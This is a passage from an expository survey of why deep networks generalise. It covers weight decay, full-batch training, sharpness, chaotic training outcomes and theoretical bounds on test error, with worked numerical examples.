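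The random-start column is more relevant to ordinary training. In that column, adding weight decay to momentum and augmentation raised accuracy from 93.4 to 95.3 per cent, removing 29 per cent of the remaining errors. Weight decay is therefore useful, although the procedure already generalises without it.

### Weight decay in large models

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and co-authors argued in 2024 that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser in modern deep learning, and that it helps by changing the training dynamics. In image networks trained for many passes over the data, they found that it strengthens the implicit bias of SGD.

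Scale-invariant networks show one way this can happen. In the earlier example with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the norm of the weights levelled off at about 3.2. Without decay, the norm keeps growing. Its fourth power rises by about 2η² per step, so from a small start the norm reaches about 6.7 after 100,000 steps. The effective step size is then about 0.002, against 0.01 with decay, so switching off the decay also makes the steps about 4.5 times smaller. An experiment that compares test errors with and without decay cannot separate the effect of the decay itself from that of the smaller steps unless it corrects for the difference in step size.

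D'Angelo and co-authors found that weight decay lowered the training loss and made training more stable in language models that see each text about once. If weight decay had helped by making the models fit the training data less closely, the training loss would have risen. They instead attribute the benefit to a better balance between fast progress and the noise of random batches. These results favour the third view, which treats weight decay as part of the training procedure.

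In 2025, Konwoo Kim and co-authors studied how best to train a language model on a fixed, limited amount of text with unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With standard settings, repeating the text more often or enlarging the model eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the usual strength, and with it the loss on new text fell steadily as the models grew.

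In the earlier AdamW example, weight decay acted over about 33,000 steps. Multiplying λ by 30 would shorten this to about 1,100 steps, so the influence of old gradients on the weights would fade much sooner. Kim and co-authors' result is good evidence that strong explicit regularisation matters when a large model can memorise its data, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from smaller weights, the faster fading of old gradients or larger effective steps.

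### Training without batch noise

If weight decay works partly by strengthening the bias of SGD, the next ingredient to remove is the randomness of the batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step. Simply switching from batches of 128 to the full batch lowered the accuracy on held-out images from 95.7 to 75.4 per cent. They then changed the procedure step by step:

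| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.7% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.4% |
| Ten times as many passes, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.4% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.9% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.5% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.7% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, here 0.25, which prevents sudden large moves. Training for more steps and clipping gradients closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap. By then the training loss was similar to SGD's, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation rather than from lacking a special tendency to reach good minima.

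The gradient penalty mimics a bias that SGD has because its steps are finite. On the loss ½hx², one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh, while gradient flow over a time η multiplies it by e^(−ηh). For ηh = 0.1, these factors are 0.9 and 0.9048. Adding (η/4)‖∇ℒ‖² to the loss raises the curvature to h + ½ηh², which changes the flow's factor to e^(−0.105), or about 0.9003. To second order in η, a step of gradient descent therefore matches gradient flow on the loss plus a penalty on large gradients.

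With random batches, the corresponding penalty is

(η/4) × the average over batches of ‖∇ℒ_B‖²,

where ℒ_B is the loss on batch B. This average equals the squared norm of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients, so the penalty is high wherever the batches disagree. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed blocks of images, without any random sampling.

Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.7 to 95.8 per cent, which suggests that the penalty replaces something SGD already does. With squared error, every batch gradient is zero at a perfect fit, and so is the penalty. Unlike weight decay, it therefore cannot rank perfect fits and can only influence which one the run approaches.

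Adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient was much less successful. With the original settings, one kind of noise lowered the accuracy to 61.4 per cent and another raised it to only 79.3 per cent, so the structure of the noise, or the settings used with it, must matter.

The runs in the table still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch descent then reached 95.1 per cent accuracy, against 95.2 for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Random noise is therefore not necessary for good predictions, at least on this task. But this does not refute the third view, because the full-batch procedure was designed to reproduce the bias of SGD. All the runs also used weight decay, so the experiment does not show that the training path would be enough on its own.

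### The same function at different sharpness

Geiping and colleagues noticed that clipping and the gradient penalty also led to visibly flatter regions. Keskar and co-authors similarly observed in 2016 that small batches lead to flatter minima and better predictions than large ones. Flatness could explain many of these results if it predicted test error.

Dinh and co-authors pointed out a basic difficulty in 2017. As in the linear two-weight network, the ReLU network

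f(x) = w_2 max(0, w_1x)

can compute the same function at very different sharpness. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and label 1, and the loss is (1 − f(1))². For any α > 0, replacing the perfect fit (1, 1) by (α, 1/α) leaves every output unchanged, but the sharpness becomes 2(α² + 1/α²):

| α | Weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| 10 | (10, 0.1) | about 200 |
| 100 | (100, 0.01) | about 20,000 |

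All three settings have the same test error on any data. In larger ReLU networks, one can rescale each hidden neuron in the same way, so every network that predicts well has arbitrarily sharp copies that predict equally well. A low test error therefore does not require low sharpness.

Sharpness could still predict test error among the solutions that training reaches. Large steps and weight decay both keep training away from the sharpest copies.

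One can also define sharpness so that rescaling has no effect. *Adaptive sharpness* does this by measuring each weight's change as a fraction of its size. If each weight w_i changes to w_i(1 + δ_i) from a perfect fit, the loss is (δ_1 + δ_2)² to leading order, and its largest curvature with respect to the δ_i is 4 for every α.

In 2023, Andriushchenko and co-authors tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP and the language model BERT. Sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper solutions had lower errors on data from a different source than the training data.

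Sharpness should correlate with the learning rate, because the step size limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in. If larger steps improve predictions for some other reason, flatter networks will also predict better, even if their flatness contributes nothing. The study is strong evidence against flatness as a general predictor of generalisation. Lowering sharpness may still help in particular settings, as the success of sharpness-aware minimisation suggests. But that method changes the whole training run, so a lower test error does not establish that the flatness of the final point is the cause.

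### The flattest points

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when training reaches the lowest possible sharpness. They ran full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images at a time, using six architectures and four image datasets. At each iteration, their method doubles or halves the step size to find roughly the largest step that keeps the loss below a reference value based on earlier losses, so the loss can rise temporarily. The product of step size and sharpness was often above 2 from the start, so the runs were at the edge of stability without a long period of progressive sharpening.

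With squared error and K classes, many runs reduced the sharpness to exactly 2/K (0.2 for ten classes), which is the lowest value possible. The loss averages the squared errors of the K outputs, so its second derivative with respect to the bias of any one output is 2/K, whatever the other weights are. This derivative is a diagonal entry of the Hessian, and the sharpness, which is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, is at least as large as every diagonal entry.

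The same matrix shows why reaching this minimum can be harmful. The mixed second derivative between the added constant and an output weight is 2/K times the average output of the hidden neuron feeding that weight. If this average is not zero, the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/K. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so its average is zero only if it outputs zero on every training image. So if the last hidden layer uses ReLU, a network at the lowest possible sharpness gives the same output for every training image.

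The experiments match this calculation. Some runs got stuck in the flattest regions early and hardly reduced the training loss. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where three of the researchers work, adds that the accuracy of these runs stayed close to random guessing and that their hidden layers received very small gradients. Galli and colleagues found that these regions consist of nearly stationary points, at least some of which are saddles. Other runs approached a sharpness of 2/K without reaching it, and often achieved low training loss and high test accuracy.

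At a sharpness of 2/K, the stability limit allows step sizes up to K. When Galli and colleagues kept the steps below K, the runs could pass through slightly sharper valleys, and runs that had previously failed now learned well. The same problem appeared in the network with three weights, where the flattest minimum was at zero. These findings show that flatness alone is not enough for good predictions. They leave open whether flatter minima generalise better among networks that fit the training data, because the failed runs had not fit it.

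### Runs that differ by one bit

Large steps can also make the result of training unpredictable. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026), gradient descent on matrix factorisation becomes chaotic when the step size is close to the largest at which it can converge. An arbitrarily small change to the starting weights can then substantially change the outcome, whereas smaller steps give stable results. The paper also reports chaos in deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

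Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured how often tiny changes alter where a training run ends up. They trained a 12-layer convolutional network on MNIST with half the labels randomised, using SGD with momentum, weight decay and the same batch order in every run. Training drives several neurons in the network's last hidden layer to zero, and the set of zeroed neurons identifies the run's destination. A grid of 255 × 255 starting points led to 1,772 different destinations.

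Let p(ε) be the probability that two runs whose starting weights differ by about ε reach different destinations. For small ε, Ly and Gong fitted

p(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ = 1, making the difference ε in starting weights ten times smaller makes the probability p(ε) of a change of destination ten times smaller. The measured φ was 0.0126 in a tiny network with four weights, so halving p(ε) requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.0126), or about 10²⁴. In the 12-layer network, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε, so greater precision in the starting weights made the destination no more predictable.

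The experiments also included the smallest change that a computer can represent, flipping the last bit of a single weight. Of the networks that differed from a reference start by one such bit, 60.7 per cent reached one particular destination. If two of these runs are chosen at random, the probability that exactly one reached it is therefore 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, or 47.7 per cent. Repeating a run on ordinary processors from the same weights always gave exactly the same network, so hardware errors are not the cause.

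Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions on most inputs. A study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026 covered about 500,000 training runs, including residual networks and BERT. Sina's *自然·机器智能：只差一个比特，AI为何走向不同结局？* (2026) reports that, as the starting difference between two of the study's 12-layer networks shrank, the share of inputs on which they disagreed levelled off at about 2.9 per cent, so their test accuracies can differ by at most about 2.9 points.

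This fits the first and fourth views fairly well, since many different destinations are about equally good. It counts against any version of the third view in which good predictions depend on the exact path. The general training settings still matter. According to Sina, the 12-layer network had its lowest test error at a learning rate of 0.1, where its destination was unpredictable. At 0.001 the results became reproducible, but the test error was higher. Most of the other configurations showed the same trade-off. An exception was the 12-layer network on MNIST with correct labels, where the destinations were still unpredictable but lowering the learning rate did not raise the test error.

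## What is proved about the test error of trained deep networks

Experiments show which changes to training raise the test error, but only a theorem can guarantee a bound on the test error of a network that nobody has tested. The convergence results bound only the training loss, and the volume argument bounds the test error of a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data, not one trained by gradient descent. A full proof would have to show which solutions gradient descent finds and how far their test error can exceed their training error.

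Most of the theory concerns the gap between training and test error. The classical approach counts weights. Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber put the gap under this approach at order √(LD/n), for L layers, D weights and n examples. With ten layers, a million weights and 50,000 examples, this is about 14, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) therefore measure the size of the weights instead of their number.

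### Bounds based on the size of the weights

The *spectral norm* of a matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. A ReLU network can therefore multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. For ten layers with spectral norm 2, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For 20 such layers it is over a million, but for ten layers with spectral norm 1.1 it is about 2.6.

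The margin of an example is the output for its correct class minus the largest other output. For inputs of length 1, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues says that, with high probability, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C/(γ√n),

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for chance. If s_l is the spectral norm of layer l and b_l is the sum of the lengths of its neurons' incoming weight vectors, then

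C = s_1s_2⋯s_L · (Σ (b_l/s_l)^(2/3))^(3/2).

In simplified form, the proof has three steps:

1. For each layer, make a finite list of matrices such that every allowed weight matrix acts on the training data almost like one on the list.
2. Replace the layers by matrices from the lists. Each later layer multiplies the resulting error by at most its spectral norm, which is where the product comes from. If the lists are fine enough, the outputs change by much less than γ, so examples with margins above γ keep their predicted class.
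3. Only finitely many networks remain. For M networks, the training and test errors all agree to within about √(log M/n).

Since b_l is never smaller than s_l, the second factor of C is at least L^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten layers. C is therefore at least 32,000 for the network with ten layers of spectral norm 2. With margins of 1, that network would need about 100 billion examples to bring the last term down to 0.1.

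A bound that divides by the margin must also include the product of the weight norms, because multiplying the last layer by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000. Without the product, this rescaling would shrink the bound almost to zero, even for a network that had memorised random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls normalising the margin in this way critical for a valid bound.

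The bound is too large to predict a test error, but it can rank tasks by difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but the margins divided by C were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

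A better proof cannot simply remove the product of the layers' norms, because Bartlett and colleagues showed that the set of all ReLU networks with a given product can fit random signs to a degree proportional to that product. An individual network with a large product can still compute a very simple function. For example, if ten layers alternate between the diagonal matrices diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2), the product is 1,024 but the output is always zero.

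Weight decay limits the product, because the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

s_1s_2⋯s_L ≤ (‖θ‖²/L)^(L/2).

With ten layers, halving ‖θ‖² divides this limit by 32. However, shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous network equally lowers the margins by the same factor as the product, so the test-error bound does not improve. Weight decay improves the bound only if it leads to weights with larger margins relative to their size. Bartlett and colleagues saw no visible improvement in the normalised margins when they used weight decay, and they leave open whether SGD finds networks with large margins. Later theory of gradient flow proves convergence in direction only to a stationary point of the margin problem, where the margin can be poor.

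### Bounds that fail on the solutions training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on n MNIST images, one image per step, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, mainly because the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

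Nagarajan and Kolter traced loose bounds on test error to *uniform convergence*, the requirement that training and test error be close for every function in a class at once. The usual remedy is to shrink the class, for example to networks with small weights. They constructed a learning task in which the bound stays loose even when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

Each input in their example has a signal part, 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a noise part z, with D Gaussian coordinates and a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives it signal weights 2nu and noise weights Σ y_i z_i. Suppose D = 1,024n.

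- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct label and the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 1. The classifier is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.
- On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own z, which adds about 32 towards the correct label.
- On a copy of a training example with z replaced by −z, the same 32 counts against the correct label. The total is about −28, so the classifier is wrong.

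The classifier therefore gets every example wrong in the training set's mirror image, the set with all the noise parts reversed. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, this set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If it excludes at most a quarter, then for at least half of all datasets, both the dataset and its mirror image remain. The bound must then hold for a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example in one of the remaining datasets wrong, so it cannot be much below 1.

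Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the trained network misclassified all of them, even with about 60,000 points. This part of the argument relies on an experiment because they had no formula for the trained network. For deep networks, they conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

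The result rules out only two-sided bounds, which also fail when the training error is much higher than the test error, a difference that does no harm in practice. It also does not rule out useful uniform bounds for training with weight decay.

One reply, from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, is to prove a uniform bound for a simpler surrogate of the trained predictor and separately bound the difference between the two. For linear regression with more features than examples, the trained predictor is the smallest-norm fit, and the surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same labels with the noise removed. Uniform convergence works for the surrogate but not for the trained predictor. The authors applied this method to linear regression and to an example modelled on that of Nagarajan and Kolter, but not to deep networks.

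Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, give a reply closer to weight decay. They study a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, in settings where uniform convergence fails. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier with a margin close enough to the largest possible has almost no test error, but one with half the largest margin can fail completely.

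The linear example of Nagarajan and Kolter shows how close to the maximum the margin may have to be to guarantee a low test error. When D is very large, the trained classifier has the largest possible margin, about 6/√n after its weights are scaled to length 1. Removing the signal weights leaves a classifier that guesses at random on new examples, yet its margin is about 5.7/√n, or 94 per cent of the maximum. A guarantee that improves gradually with the margin would be almost as strong for the second classifier as for the first.

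As weight decay tends to zero, the global minimum of the logistic loss attains the largest margin, so this result can explain why that minimum generalises. It does not show that gradient descent gets close enough to the minimum. Glasgow and colleagues also strengthened the negative result by showing that one-sided uniform bounds fail in these settings too, if the same bound has to work for a whole family of data distributions.

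Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber analyse a training run in a deep network. They prove that noisy gradient descent stays near minima of the expected loss, assuming that the step sizes shrink at least as fast as 1/t and that the expected loss is convex along paths from nearby weights to these minima. A uniform bound then has to cover only neighbourhoods of these minima. Its main term is of order SLδ/√n, where S is the largest product of spectral norms in the neighbourhoods and δ is their radius.

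For S = 1,024, L = 10 and 50,000 examples, that term is below 0.1 only if δ is below about 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also limits only the gap between training and test error, so it does not show that the minimum is good. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection also applies to it, because it is still a uniform bound.

### Splitting the test error into three parts

Wang and colleagues avoid measuring the complexity of a class. Their bound uses one cell of inputs around each training example. If f is the network, g the true function and (x_i, y_i) the training example in the cell containing x, then

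E‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ 3E‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² + 3E‖f(x_i) − y_i‖² + 3E‖y_i − g(x)‖².

They call the three terms the prediction variation error, the optimisation error and the data error.

The optimisation error is the training loss with each example weighted by the probability that a new input falls in its cell. If all cells are equally likely, it equals six times the training loss. If one of 1,000 cells contains a tenth of all new inputs, its example has a hundred times as much weight in this error as in the training loss. Wang and colleagues suggest reweighting the training loss to correct for this. Their guarantee that the training loss becomes small depends on their convergence theorem, whose separation condition almost never holds for noisy labels.

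They bound the prediction variation layer by layer. With a linear output layer, the output of their residual network is a sum with one contribution from each block, numbered from 0. Let V_l be the average squared variation of block l's contribution within a cell. After k steps, V_l is at most

(1 − 2ηλ(a_0 + … + a_l + l + 2))^k V_l(0) + 2C_l(l + 2)ε + two further terms.

Here a_r describes how the output of block r scales with its inner weights, ε measures how far the blocks are from exact scaling, and C_l is a constant for the block. The first term shrinks because weight decay shrinks the weights. The other terms are small when the gradient of the training loss is small compared with λ and the regularised objective was low at the start.

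This bound can guarantee that V_l falls to a fraction c of its starting value only if V_l(0) exceeds 2C_l(l + 2)ε/c. If the constants are the same for every block, the threshold for the ninth block is five times that for the first. Wang and colleagues use this to interpret experiments in which early layers settle first and later layers go on learning more complex features. The bound may not guarantee a decrease in a later block's variation until that variation has grown large enough.

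This explanation is weak. When V_l is below the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the variation may still fall. The rate of shrinkage also suggests the opposite, because if every a_r is 1, the first term shrinks at a rate of 6ηλ per step for the first block and 38ηλ for the ninth. Wang and colleagues describe these links to layerwise learning as qualitative.

The data error causes more serious difficulties. Suppose each of d outputs has label noise of variance σ². Averaged over the noise, the data error is

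3σ²d + 3E‖g(x_i) − g(x)‖².

The first part does not depend on n, because each additional example adds another cell with another noisy label. The bound that Wang and colleagues prove contains 6σ²d, which is 0.6 for ten outputs and σ = 0.1. Learning methods can average out noise, since the mean of 100 labels from similar inputs has a noise variance of only σ²/100, but the decomposition does not account for this because it compares the network with individual labels. Even if the network exactly equals g, and so has zero true error, the data and optimisation errors sum to at least 6σ²d on average.

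The second part of the data error comes from approximating g by one constant per cell. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe the general problem that in high dimensions the nearest training example is usually far away, so knowing that similar inputs have similar outputs hardly helps.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit cube, g is the sum of the coordinates divided by √20, and there is no label noise. Dividing the cube into 2²⁰ equal cells, with one example at the centre of each, takes about a million examples but only halves the side length. The variance of g within a cell is 1/48, a quarter of its overall variance of 1/12. For a network equal to g, the data and variation errors are each 3/48, so the bound is 1/8. This is larger than the true error of always predicting the average of g, which is 1/12.

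Wang and colleagues allow cells of other shapes, and thin slabs on which g is almost constant would make the data error close to zero. But if the network fits the noiseless labels, then f(x_i) = g(x_i) ≈ g(x) throughout each slab, so the variation error is almost exactly three times the test error. We would then need to know that the test error is small to show that the bound is small.

### Composed functions and the global minimum

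More examples help much faster if the target has a structure that a deep network can use. For a general function of d inputs with ν bounded derivatives, the standard guarantee is that the squared error falls as

n^(−2ν/(2ν+d)).

Suppose the target is h(g(x)), where g maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers and has eight bounded derivatives, while h has only two. As a single function of 15 inputs, the target has only two bounded derivatives, so the exponent is −4/19. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 56,000 times as many examples.

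Jacot and colleagues prove that deep networks can do much better on such targets. They build a network from several stages, each with one hidden layer and a limited number of outputs. If the target is a composition of functions, the error at the global minimum of a regularised loss falls as n^(−2/(2+r)), apart from constants. Here r is the largest value of (number of inputs + 3)/ν among the functions in the composition, but at least 2. In the example, this ratio is 18/8 for g and 6/2 for h, so r = 3. Reducing the error tenfold now takes about 320 times as many examples.

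Two stages make a three-layer network, because the last matrix of the first stage and the first matrix of the second combine into one. The theorem also covers deeper networks, as long as they have at least as many stages as the target. Extra stages can copy their input, as in Jacot's earlier work on very deep networks, and this raises the penalty only in proportion to their number.

The objective is minimised over all the layers jointly, but the theorem does not analyse training. It assumes that the run has reached the global minimum or a solution whose regularised loss is within a constant factor of the minimum loss. Jacot and colleagues note that finding the global minimum is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a simple norm penalty. The theorem also requires the stages to be infinitely wide.

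The penalty involves the weight norms and the *Lipschitz constant* of each stage, so it also differs from ordinary weight decay. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a stage can increase the distance between two inputs, and it can be much smaller than the product of the spectral norms. A second version of the theorem uses a penalty with spectral norms instead, but its rate is worse when several of the functions are hard to learn.

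Jacot and colleagues ran experiments with ordinary weight decay on artificial data with composed targets. As the training set grew, the test error of deep networks fell faster than that of kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, at close to the predicted rates. The advantage was largest when h was the harder part to learn. The bound was about ten million times too large, although it fell with n at about the same rate as the test error. Jacot and colleagues suggest that large step sizes keep the Lipschitz constants from growing too large, which would explain why weight decay was enough. If so, the low test error depends on both the penalty and the training path.

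### Depth and gradient descent

For very wide networks of any depth in the kernel regime, the known guarantees for kernel methods bound the test error after all the layers are trained together. But these guarantees are weak. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) state in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that kernel methods need on the order of d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in d inputs, even if the polynomial has a simple structure.

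Nichani and colleagues prove a benefit of depth outside the kernel regime. Their main example is a target of the form q(xᵀAx), where A is a fixed matrix and q is a function of one variable. They train a three-layer network as follows:

1. The first layer keeps its random starting weights throughout.
2. The second layer starts at zero and takes a single gradient step. Apart from scale and sign, each of its neurons then receives the same input, an average of the training labels weighted by how similar each example is to x. For these targets, that average is nearly proportional to xᵀAx.
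3. The second layer's biases take new random values, and the last layer trains with weight decay on a fresh set of examples. It only has to learn q, because the neurons it combines all depend on the same single number.

Learning the target with the three-layer network takes about d² examples if q is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For d = 100 and a cubic q, the target is a polynomial of degree 6 in x. The network then needs on the order of 10,000 examples and a kernel method about 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms.

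Nichani and colleagues also show that gradient descent can efficiently learn a function with three layers that no training method can efficiently learn with two. For a suitable A, the three-layer procedure learns max(0, xᵀAx) from a number of examples polynomial in d. A two-layer network cannot approximate this function equally well unless its width or its weights grow faster than any polynomial in d.

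The theorem covers the whole training procedure, but that procedure differs greatly from normal practice. The layers never train together, and only the last trains for more than one step. With the other layers fixed, the regularised loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so it has no spurious minima. Weight decay acts only on this layer and does not affect which features the network learns.

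Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (*The Computational Advantage of Depth*, 2025) study gradient descent on targets with a hierarchy of hidden features. Learning the features in stages turns one high-dimensional problem into a sequence of lower-dimensional ones, so a deep network needs far fewer examples than a shallow one. They prove this in a controlled training setting and argue that more common training procedures work through the same mechanism.

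Researchers are extending this approach to other kinds of hierarchy. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) introduces another simplified model of how networks learn features in stages. It cites a 2026 paper by Ren and co-authors that proves learning guarantees for random hierarchy models, in which each label generates an input through several levels of random rules, much as a grammar generates a sentence.
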